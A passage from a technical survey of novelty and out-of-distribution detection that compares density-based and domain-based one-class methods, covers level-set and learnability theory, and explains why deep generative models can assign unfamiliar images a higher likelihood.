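However, the integrated error leaves out much of the harm. It compares methods when they accept equal shares of the test targets, which amounts to resetting each threshold with a representative test set. A designer who has only the triangular examples can't do that. With two features, a threshold meant to reject 10% of genuine members would reject 42% of them, even with a perfect estimate of the training density.

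In a separate test on the three clouds, with representative training data, Tax checked whether each method rejected the share of targets it was set to reject. Parzen and NN-d did so almost exactly. SVDD and the single normal distribution did so only with larger training sets. The mixture, the autoencoder and the self-organizing map missed the preset rate by a wide margin, and more data did not help. So the self-organizing map is one of the hardest methods to set to a chosen false rejection rate, although it was one of the two best on the triangular data.

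Tax left the triangular data out of this test because the preset and actual rates would agree only when the rule accepts nearly the whole class. The Parzen method's reliability in matching the preset rate therefore depends on training examples that have the frequencies met in use.

### Bad examples among the good ones

A method that accepts rare members of a class may also accept faulty measurements. To test this, Tax added five remote outliers to the training examples from the round cloud and labelled them as targets. Parzen's performance hardly changed, because each outlier added only a small bump far from the class. K-means and k-centres were not harmed, because each had ten centres, more than the class needed, and could use about five for the outliers. SVDD was not harmed either, but only because of its slack, which also makes it sensitive to frequency. NN-d performed much worse, because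 it accepts a large area around an isolated outlier, as the union of balls does.

When Tax labelled the five outliers correctly, only the version of SVDD that trains on outliers improved significantly. The Parzen and prototype methods that could also use the labels gained little.

### A pump at untested speeds and loads

The most practical test used vibration measurements from a small water pump. The targets came from a healthy pump running at five speeds and three loads, and the outliers from a pump with a loose foundation, an imbalance or a failing bearing. Tax trained four methods on different selections of speeds and loads and tested them on all fifteen combinations.

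| Healthy conditions in training | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All speeds and loads | 216 | SVDD little better than the density methods |
| Three speeds, two loads | 83 | SVDD clearly best |
| Lowest and highest speed, lowest and highest load | 64 | SVDD clearly best |
| One speed, all loads | 41 | all poor, SVDD slightly ahead |
| All speeds, one load | 78 | NN-d best, SVDD relatively poor |

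With three speeds and two loads, the single normal distribution accepted every input, healthy or faulty. Parzen and NN-d accepted only about half of the healthy test measurements, even with thresholds meant to accept all of them. With only the four extreme combinations of speed and load, Parzen and NN-d did even worse, while SVDD continued to do well.

This is good evidence for choosing training examples at the edges of a class, as an engineer might when test time is limited. But it doesn't test the effect of frequencies alone, because the training set left out some speeds and loads altogether, and each method had to fill those gaps. NN-d does not take into account how often an example occurs, yet it failed in the same way as Parzen. SVDD probably succeeded because its smooth boundary covered the gaps, which helps only if the pump is also healthy under the missing conditions.

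In a separate comparison with representative pump data, Tax computed four kinds of features from the vibrations. Parzen was among the best methods on the power spectrum, where the methods differed little, and was the best on a related spectrum that separated healthy from faulty pumps poorly. On another set of features, with 91 training examples, the autoencoder and the self-organizing map did better than Parzen, but not significantly.

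### Changing the share of a patient group

Medical imaging provides a more recent test with far more data. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on chest X-rays of healthy patients from three large public collections. They varied the share of one group, such as women or older patients, from 0% to 100%, keeping the total number of training images constant. Every test set had equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. The main detector was an autoencoder, and a second type of network gave the same pattern.

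As a group's share of the training set shrank, its images got higher novelty scores and more of its healthy patients set off false alarms. To compare groups, Meissen and colleagues used a version of the AUROC that takes the detection rate from all patients but the false alarm rate from one group. This score changed almost linearly with the group's share, with a correlation of about 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, where the score for white patients depended only weakly on their share. The researchers could estimate the score for any mixture from the results at shares of 0% and 100% alone, with an average error below 0.01.

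The straight line suggests that these detectors respond to frequency over the whole range. If they described only a domain, they should improve sharply once the training set included enough of a group to cover its region, and change little after that. An autoencoder normally learns by reducing its average error, so a common group influences it more than a rare one. But the experiment can't completely separate frequency from coverage, because fewer images of a group also leave larger gaps between them.

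Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal results for the two groups. On one of the three collections, a balanced training set gave a score of 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, and the fairest training set contained only women. On the other two, the fairest sets contained 70% and 80% women. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups are harder for the detectors to represent, in which case correcting the frequencies will not be enough.

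*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for brain scans, also reports differences between groups. Every detector was more likely to flag normal tissue in older people and rated men's brains as more anomalous than women's. The most accurate detectors were among the least biased. These results don't show whether training frequencies caused the differences, since older brains may simply vary more. Experiments that change each group's share of the training data are better evidence about the effect of frequency.

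### Rare members and mistakes look alike

Different detectors can make opposite mistakes about a rare group. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 individuals with equal shares of true outliers. They then removed up to 80% of one group at random, which made it sparser without changing its distribution. The detectors looked for outliers in the same data they were fitted to, so the group was rare in use as well as in training.

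An isolation forest, which scores an example by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, flagged too many members of the thinned group. An autoencoder did the same to a lesser degree. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an example with the density around its neighbours, instead flagged fewer members of the thinned group and produced more false alarms in the full-sized one. Judging density locally therefore removed the bias against the rare group, but when that group's true outliers formed a cluster, they became harder to tell from its ordinary members, which thinning had scattered.

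The detector FairOD remained robust. It is an autoencoder trained with extra terms that penalise differences between groups in how often it flags people and how many true outliers it finds. This training requires knowing which groups to protect. Ding and colleagues also found that FairOD became unfair when some members of a group misreported their membership and related features.

In factories, the rare group may be a product with only a few training images, while other training images contain unnoticed defects. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with detectors that store descriptions of small image patches and flag any new patch far from all of them. PatchCore stores patches that differ as much as possible from each other, much as k-centres spreads its balls over a class. It kept patches from the rare products but also many from the defects. SoftPatch first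 discards the 15% of patches with the highest local outlier factor, which removed defects but also most patches from the rare products.

Jung and colleagues distinguish defects from rare products by looking at the whole image. A small defect changes a few patches but hardly affects the overall description of a screw or a pill, while a rare product has a different overall description. Their system estimates how many training images show the same product, cleans the full set of patches as SoftPatch does, and then puts back the patches from rare products. It did better than earlier detectors in most of their tests. But it assumes that the few images of each rare product contain no defects, because with one or four images there is no majority to show what is normal.

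## Whether a domain is more than a thresholded density

Any bounded region with volume V defines a density that equals 1/V inside it and zero outside. Thresholding that density anywhere between 0 and 1/V recovers the region, so a domain-based classifier could count as a density-based one with a very crude density. Hendrickx and colleagues lean toward this view in their survey. They group the one-class support vector machine with methods that identify dense and sparse parts of feature space, because its boundary encloses the training data.

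Any region can be rewritten as a thresholded density, however badly it fits the class, so the rewriting doesn't show that boundary methods learn anything about frequencies. A stronger claim is that, given enough examples, a boundary method converges to a level set of the density they were drawn from.

### Where the one-class support vector machine ends up

Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved this claim for the one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. In their version, training minimises

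(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²,

where f is the score, n is the number of examples, and the second term penalises scores that change abruptly. The constant λ does the job of ν in the earlier version. It stays fixed as the data grow, because it determines how much of the class lies inside the boundary, and the kernel width shrinks instead.

As the width approaches zero, the penalty approaches λ times the integral of f(x)². The score at one point then no longer constrains the score at its neighbours. With unlimited data, the best score at x is the value of f that minimises

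p(x) max(0, 1 − f) + λf².

Below f = 1, the derivative is −p(x) + 2λf, which is zero at f = p(x)/(2λ). Where p(x) is above 2λ, the best value is 1, since a higher score would only add to the penalty. The score therefore converges to the density divided by 2λ, capped at 1, and below the cap it ranks inputs exactly as the density does.

A threshold t between 0 and 1 on this score gives a region that approaches the level set where the density is at least 2λt. The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a bounded density on a bounded region, that 2λ is below the density's peak, and that the kernel width shrinks slowly enough for every neighbourhood to keep gaining examples. It covers only thresholds below 1, where the limiting score levels off, so it excludes the standard machine, which accepts inputs with a score of at least 1.

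Convergence may also be very slow. Vert and Vert give a bound on how far the objective lies above its minimum. For a class spread evenly over a ball, this bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/5) with two features and n^(−1/17) with ten, where n is the number of examples. Halving it takes about 32 times as many examples with two features and about 130,000 times as many with ten.

In the limit, the machine has the same weakness as a density rule. For the triangular training density from the previous section, with 2λ = 1 and t = 0.632, the accepted region approaches the interval from 0.158 to 0.842, which excludes 31.6% of members if they are evenly spread in use. Tax's SVDD did well on triangular data, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem describes a kernel that keeps narrowing as examples accumulate. A wider kernel smooths out some of the differences in frequency.

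### A level set as a border between two classes

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that finding a level set is the same task as ordinary two-class learning. Let μ be a known reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution over a box, and let h(x) be the density of the class relative to μ. To find where h is above t, one mixes t artificial points from μ with every class example and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The posterior probability that a point at x is a class example is

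h(x) / (h(x) + t),

which is above one half exactly where h(x) is above t. For the triangular density and a threshold of 0.632, this means 632 evenly scattered points for every 1,000 examples.

By the theorem, a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error on this mixture if and only if the regions they accept approach the level set. The theorem requires the class to have a density relative to μ, so μ must cover every place where the class can occur. It also requires that h equal t only on a set with zero probability under μ. A class that is uniform relative to μ violates this second condition at one value of t, and at that value there is no border to find.

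Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a support vector machine trained this way converges to the level set as the training sample grows. They assume a closed and bounded feature space, a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, and a smoothness penalty that shrinks at a suitable rate.

This lets designers compare detectors without real outliers, since they can estimate the error from a test set and additional artificial points. Steinwart and colleagues tried it on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised in 11,664 hourly records with 12 features each. Their machine and a mixture of normal distributions had much lower errors than the one-class support vector machine and a single normal distribution at nearly all thresholds. They concede that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, which uses no reference distribution. The comparison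 also scores each method on how well it finds a density level set, so it doesn't test whether a level set was the right thing to look for.

### A target that ignores frequencies

A designer who distrusts the frequencies in the training set wants the support of the class rather than a level set of the training density. The support is essentially the set of points where the density is above zero, so the triangular and uniform densities on the interval from 0 to 1 have the same support.

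As the threshold on a density falls towards zero, the level set grows until it fills the support. A domain is therefore a limiting case of a thresholded density, where frequencies no longer matter. A method that converges to a level set at a higher threshold need not recover the domain. The support is also harder to estimate than such a level set, because its edge depends on the rarest members of the class.

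Garov and Chaudhuri give a procedure that uses only the supports of the distributions. It considers every pair of class and outlier distributions that could have produced the examples, and accepts a point only if an outlier could not occur there under any of those pairs. If outliers are always more than a known distance τ from the class, a simple version accepts everything within τ of a training example. For the examples 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 and τ = 0.5, it accepts 0.5 to 2.8. This region is Duin and Pekalska's union of balls with a radius known in advance, so repeated examples cannot shrink the balls.

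The rule accepts no outliers, however often different inputs occur. Its guarantee about false rejections is weaker because it applies only when inputs occur as often as they did in the training distribution. If a region is rare in training but common in use, the balls may not cover it yet, and the rule may then wrongly reject many inputs.

A class's support must also have a boundary. If measurement noise is normally distributed, every value is possible and the support is the whole feature space. Drawing a boundary around such a class requires choosing a density level, which makes the domain a thresholded density. Duin and Pekalska avoid this by assuming that noise is bounded.

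### Side length or area

Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose side X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. No length in that range is more novel than another. But if someone records the area Y = X², the small values bunch together. Tiles with sides up to 0.1 have areas from 0 to 0.01, while tiles with sides from 0.9 to 1 have areas from 0.81 to 1. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is lowest for the largest tiles. A rule that rejects the 10% of tiles with the lowest density therefore rejects those with areas above 0.81, which are the tiles with sides above 0.9.

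Recording √X would have the opposite effect. The density of √X rises with its value, so the same rule would reject sides below 0.1. The tiles are the same in each case, and the rule always uses the exact density.

In general, if z = f(x) is an invertible and smooth change of one measurement, then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

With several features, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x). Switching from grams to kilograms divides every density by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Squaring a feature, taking its logarithm or applying a camera's brightness curve stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so it can change which inputs a rule rejects.

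### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, whether an object counts as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the model receives. Density thresholds violate this principle. Two results in the paper show how badly, both assuming that the density is positive throughout a convex region.

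Changing how inputs are described can give every point any density the designer chooses, as long as the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Stretching a single feature is enough. For example, stretching it fourfold around a point lowers the density there from 0.4 to 0.1. Any ranking of inputs is therefore the density ranking under some description.

The second result is that, with at least two features, an invertible transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For example, the centre of a standard normal distribution could trade places with a point three standard deviations out, and the transformed data would still be standard normal. A network that turns its inputs into normally distributed features therefore doesn't guarantee that points near the centre are the ordinary ones.

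These changes are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. They also give a simpler example, a set of coloured pixels in which nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as outliers, but a density rule rejects only the dark grey ones, because the white pixels lie so close together in colour space that their density equals that of the black ones.

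The level-set argument already depended on the choice of units. A level set is the smallest region that holds a given share of the class, where size means volume in the chosen units, and the rule is best against outliers that are uniform in those units. Changing the units therefore changes the assumption about outliers. Steinwart and colleagues make the same point when they describe anomalies as depending on both a reference distribution and a threshold.

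A ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is an explicit density for outliers, avoids the problem because a change of units divides both densities by the same factor. If the sides of outlying tiles are also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the ratio is 1 for every tile, whether x is the side or the area. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that such ratios are therefore a principled method and not merely a repair. The ratio still requires a guess at q, but the guess is explicit, so others can examine it.

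### What survives a change of units

The support of a class contains the same tiles whether they are measured by side or by area. If the sides of square tiles lie between 0 and 1, so do their areas, and a tile with a side of 1.2 is outside the support under either measure.

Methods that estimate the support don't share this immunity, because most of them rely on distances. For the examples 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3, the union of balls has a radius of 0.8 and covers 0.2 to 3.1. Squaring the examples gives 1.00, 1.44, 2.25 and 5.29, for which the radius is 3.04 and the upper limit is 8.33. In the original units, the classifier now covers 0 to 2.89, so it accepts an input at 0.1 that it previously rejected and rejects one at 3 that it previously accepted. SVDD has the same problem, because the smallest sphere around the squared measurements may not cover the same inputs as the smallest sphere around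 the original ones.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use the support to answer Le Lan and Dinh. If outliers never fall inside the support, a perfect density is zero for them and positive for every member of the class, and no change of units can reverse that. They consider this assumption realistic for photographs of animals and vehicles, since no number of draws would produce a house number, but they admit that nobody can test it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any amount of Gaussian noise makes every combination of pixel values possible.

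Noise removes the strict guarantee, but the harm depends on the number of features. Class B in the first section has a density of 0.4 at its centre and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at x = 12. To make these equal, a change of units would have to compress the scale at 12 about 10¹⁴ times more than at the centre, which no ordinary change does. With a thousand features, however, stretching each one by 10% in one region changes the density there by a factor of about 10⁴¹. The choice of units therefore matters mainly near the edge of a class when there are few features, but it can matter almost anywhere for images, which have many.

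### What nobody can guarantee without knowing the outliers

Zhang and colleagues prove that every novelty score fails against some outliers, even if the designer knows the class distribution exactly. A score reduces an input to one number, so many different inputs usually share a score. Outliers can therefore have the same distribution of scores as the class, even though some inputs with a given score are more common among the outliers and others are more common in the class. The detector then rejects the same fraction of outliers as of class members at every threshold, which is no better than guessing.

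For example, suppose a class has two independent standard normal features and the score is its density, which depends only on distance from the centre. If we move every point onto the diagonal line through the centre without changing its distance from the centre, the points form a line instead of a round cloud, but their scores have the same distribution. A different score could detect the line, but it would miss some other difference. The proof assumes that the detector evaluates one input at a time and that the score doesn't uniquely identify the input.

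Fang, Li and colleagues ask when one learning algorithm can succeed for a set of possible class and outlier distributions. They require its average error to approach the best achievable at a rate that doesn't depend on which distributions are the true ones. No algorithm can do this if the set includes every combination, because classes and outliers may overlap. Even without overlap, it may still be impossible. For classifiers built from fully connected neural networks, they prove that the task is learnable without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels meet this condition, although there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

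Garov and Chaudhuri relax the requirement and let the number of examples needed depend on the true distributions. They also disprove an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the task is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple set of rules contains a perfect one. In their counterexample, each rule accepts the interval from 0 to 1 except for a single point, and no sample from the class reveals which point to exclude. They also show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything.

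Stronger assumptions do lead to working algorithms.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Region the algorithm accepts | Can the error approach zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not in general |
| Known minimum gap between class and outliers | Balls around the examples, with the gap as radius | Yes |
| Outlier density with a known degree of smoothness | Small balls around the examples | Yes |
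| Class density with a known degree of smoothness | Points where the estimated class density is high enough | Yes |
| Convex class region, two or more features | Smallest convex region around the examples | Not in general |
| Convex class region and a class density | Smallest convex region around the examples | Yes |

The distance-based and density-based algorithms each have a guarantee, but the first assumes a smooth outlier density and the second a smooth class density, and the data come only from the class distribution. If the outlier density is smooth, it can rise only gradually from zero on the class, so small balls around class examples contain few outliers. If the class density is smooth, it has to fall to zero before it reaches the outliers, so the high-density part of the class is safe to accept.

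Convexity alone fails for a class whose members lie mostly on a circle. The smallest convex region around the examples is a polygon inside the circle, and nearly every new member falls outside it. A class with a density cannot have most of its members on a curve like this.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs in use

Once a system is running, it receives unlabelled inputs that may include the outliers its training set lacked. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) shows how to learn a rejection rule from these inputs together with labelled examples of the known classes.

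They first estimate each known class's share of the new inputs. If P₀ is the distribution of the new inputs and Pᵢ that of class i, the share is the largest ν for which

P₀ = ν Pᵢ + (1 − ν) G

for some distribution G. When both have densities, this is the smallest value of the ratio p₀(x)/pᵢ(x). Whatever remains after adding up the known classes is the share of the unseen class.

Subtraction then gives the number of outliers that a rule accepts. Suppose one known class makes up an estimated 90% of the new inputs, and the rule accepts 97% of the labelled examples of that class and 88% of the new inputs. Accepted members of the known class make up 0.9 × 97% = 87.3% of the new inputs. The remaining 0.7% must be accepted outliers, which is 7% of all outliers. False rejections add 0.9 × 3% = 2.7%, for a total error of 3.4%. The designer can compute this for many rules and keep the one with the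 lowest total error, without any labelled outliers.

Sanderson and Scott prove that the error of the chosen rule approaches the lowest possible error as all the samples grow, if the set of candidate rules becomes flexible enough but not too quickly. The shares must also be identifiable, which requires that, for any class, no mixture of the other classes contains a portion with that class's distribution. This holds if every class, including the unseen one, sometimes produces inputs that no other class could, as each digit does when written clearly. If a tenth of the unseen class had exactly the distribution of a known class, the method would count that tenth as known.

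Sanderson and Scott's experiments, on 18 data sets, tested their estimates of the class shares but not the rejection rule. When all classes were known, the best older method was more accurate on average than theirs. When they withheld a class, the older methods' errors rose in proportion to its share, while their method adapted. This comparison strongly favored their method because the older ones could not represent an unseen class.

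The method also needs enough novel inputs to measure, so it cannot protect against the first one. The shares of the classes may change between training and use, but the distribution within each known class must stay the same. Suppose there are no outliers and the only class has a triangular density in training and a uniform density over the same interval in use. The ratio of the density in use to the density in training is smallest at the peak of the triangle, where it is 1/2, so the method would estimate that half the inputs come from an unseen class.

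## Why high likelihood does not mean a familiar input

A density threshold can reject an unfamiliar image only if the image gets a lower density than familiar ones. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, can estimate a density for a whole image. In 2018 researchers found that these models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

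### How a generative model scores an image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The image's likelihood is the probability or density that a model assigns to all these numbers together. Training usually maximizes the average log-likelihood of the training images.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, takes the numbers in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the values that actually occur:

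log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn the image into equally many numbers that should follow a standard normal distribution. Its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for stretching, as in the example of tiles measured by side or by area. Many flows use layers that leave half of the numbers unchanged and compute from them a shift and a scale for the other half. Such a layer is easy to undo, and its correction is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

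A variational autoencoder generates an image from a short list of hidden numbers. The likelihood of an image is an average over every possible list, which is too much to compute, so the model calculates a lower bound instead.

Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 brightness levels gives 8 bits per dimension for any image.

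### House numbers and photographs of animals

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow models on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They then tested the models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers).

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
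|---|---|---|
| Clothing | New clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| Animals and vehicles | New animals and vehicles | 3.46 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 |

The difference between house numbers and new photographs is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. So, on average, the model gives a house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as that of a new photograph of the kind it was trained on.

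PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect, and so did Glow when trained on faces or ImageNet photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The effect was not symmetric, because a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

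In the Glow model, the stretching term accounted for the higher likelihood of the house-number images. But when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt the flow so that this term was the same for every image, the house numbers still had higher likelihood.

### The most likely point never occurs

A point can have a high density and still be unlike anything the distribution produces. In a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but draws almost never land near it. A draw's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared normal values, each of which averages 1, so the distance is about √1000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

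For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2. It is about 500 higher at the origin than at a typical draw, so the density there is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times as high. Zero is the most likely value for each coordinate, but the chance that all thousand are close enough to zero to put a draw within distance 1 of the origin is below 10⁻¹²⁸⁴. This region has so much less volume than the shell around distance 31.6, where most draws land, that its higher density does not make up the difference.

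A density threshold that keeps 95% of draws accepts everything within about 32.8 of the origin, including the origin. This ball is still the smallest region that holds 95% of the distribution. Cutting out the empty inner ball of radius 29 would remove only about 10⁻⁵³ of its volume, so outliers spread uniformly, as Tax assumes, would practically never fall in the inner ball. Real outliers can fall there if they resemble the average of the class.

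A domain description can also accept the origin. The smallest sphere around 1,000 draws has a radius of about 33 and a centre near the origin, so it includes the origin. The union of balls includes it too. The difference between two independent draws is normal with variance 2 in each coordinate, so the draws are about √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart. The nearest of 1,000 draws is usually more than 40 away, so the balls need a radius above 40 to cover the examples. The origin is about 31.6 from each example and therefore lies inside every ball. To reject it, a domain description would need an inner boundary as well as an outer one.

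### Rejecting likelihoods that are too high

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that novel images with high likelihood lie outside the model's typical set. This set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy H:

| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, the log density of draws has a standard deviation of about 22. Accepting only inputs whose log density is within 44 of the average keeps about 95% of draws and rejects the origin, where it is 500 above the average.

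Their test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with that of the training set. Repeated samples from held-out familiar images determine how large a difference to allow. With Glow, the test rejected at most 2% of familiar batches and the following shares of novel ones.

| Training images | Novel images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
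| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test fails when novel and familiar images have similar likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters in various fonts nearly the same likelihoods as clothing, so the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. With a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to that of the training faces than new faces did.

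In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero lies at a typical distance from the origin. It therefore passes a test based on that distance, although one of its features is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean.

### Simple images inside a varied class

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation, that house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers' pixel values vary less. If a model's log density falls in all directions from the centre, the less varied collection has a higher average log density. For flows with a constant stretching term, an approximate calculation predicts this result whatever the network's weights. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections, as the explanation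 predicts.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a more general formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of novel ones, and p the model. The average log-likelihood of any distribution under p equals minus its entropy, minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, which measures how badly p describes it. Subtracting the average for Q from the average for P gives

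gap = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

A likelihood threshold works only if this gap is positive. Suppose P is the standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the model p matches P exactly, and Q is a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. Then KL(Q‖p) is 318 and H(Q) − H(P) is −693, so the gap is −375. The model assigns higher log-likelihood on average to samples from Q than to samples from P, because the drop in entropy is larger than the KL divergence.

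An image's local dimension is the number of ways it can vary slightly while remaining the same kind of image. A plain surface can vary in few ways, so a model may confine such images to an extremely thin region, where the density can be enormous even if the region holds almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues therefore set thresholds on both the likelihood and the local dimension.

### How wrong the model has to be

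Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density. They assume that images of house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a high density for those images is an estimation error.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also attributes the problem to the model and gives a one-dimensional example. If a class has two tight clusters at −1 and 1, the best-fitting single normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at 0, where the class has no members. Designers usually choose between models by the likelihood they assign to held-out familiar images, which does not test the density anywhere else.

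By contrast, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that poor results from a likelihood threshold do not prove that the model is badly calibrated, because a more general version of the typicality test worked well on the same kinds of models.

The figures for Glow suggest that error and entropy together produce the high likelihood of unfamiliar images. Imagine a model that describes CIFAR-10 photographs as well as Glow does but assigns a billionth of its probability to house numbers. Suppose it also describes house numbers as well as a Glow trained on them, which needs 2.06 bits per dimension. The factor of a billion adds 30 bits per image, or 0.01 per dimension, so house numbers would get 2.07 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for photographs. Such a model would almost never generate a house number, and its likelihood for photographs would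 hardly change.

To bring house numbers down to the photographs' average likelihood, the model would have to assign them less than about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ of its probability. It could not learn the difference between that and a billionth from any realistic training set. Zhang and colleagues may be right that the density is wrong, but house numbers are so much simpler than the photographs that an error far too small to notice in training is enough to give them a higher likelihood.

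### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues correct for an image's simplicity by compressing it in a standard format such as PNG and subtracting the length of the compressed file from the negative log-likelihood. A simple image then counts as novel unless its negative log-likelihood is much smaller than the length of the compressed file.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model to represent the background. It has the same design as the main model but learns from copies of the training data in which typically 10% to 20% of the values have been replaced at random. This destroys most of the specific content and leaves general statistics, such as how many pixels are black. The score is

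log p(x) − log p_background(x).

Both models should assign the background about the same likelihood, so its contribution cancels in the ratio p(x)/q(x). The background model serves as the outlier density q.

For a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Scoring images by the likelihood ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931.

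Ren and colleagues also tried the method on DNA, which is closer to a practical problem because most bacteria are still unknown to science. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on sixty discovered after 2016, using fragments of 250 letters. The likelihood depended heavily on how many letters were G or C. Using the ratio instead raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, but this still beat all the other methods they tried, including an ensemble of twenty classifiers at 0.695. The known and unknown bacteria are close relatives, so removing the background could not make them easy to tell apart. In all these experiments, the researchers tuned the background model on other outliers, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

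### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own remedy is to raise the entropy of novel images by adding random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, they prove that the gap between familiar and noisy novel images is at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p).

This bound grows with σ. In the 1,000-dimensional example, noise with σ = 1 raises the bound to 112 and the actual gap from −375 to 125. When Kim and Yoon added noise only to the images of house numbers, the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, or two and a half brightness levels out of 256.

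In real use, images don't come labeled as novel, so the method, called SPEM, adds more noise to images that look less familiar. It passes each image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, compares the resulting features with those of the stored training images, and takes the highest cosine similarity λ. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) and computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. The standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

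Kim and Yoon tested one type of flow on ten pairs of image collections, scoring one image at a time. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the pairs, with the familiar collection listed first.

| Familiar / novel | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Ratio | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
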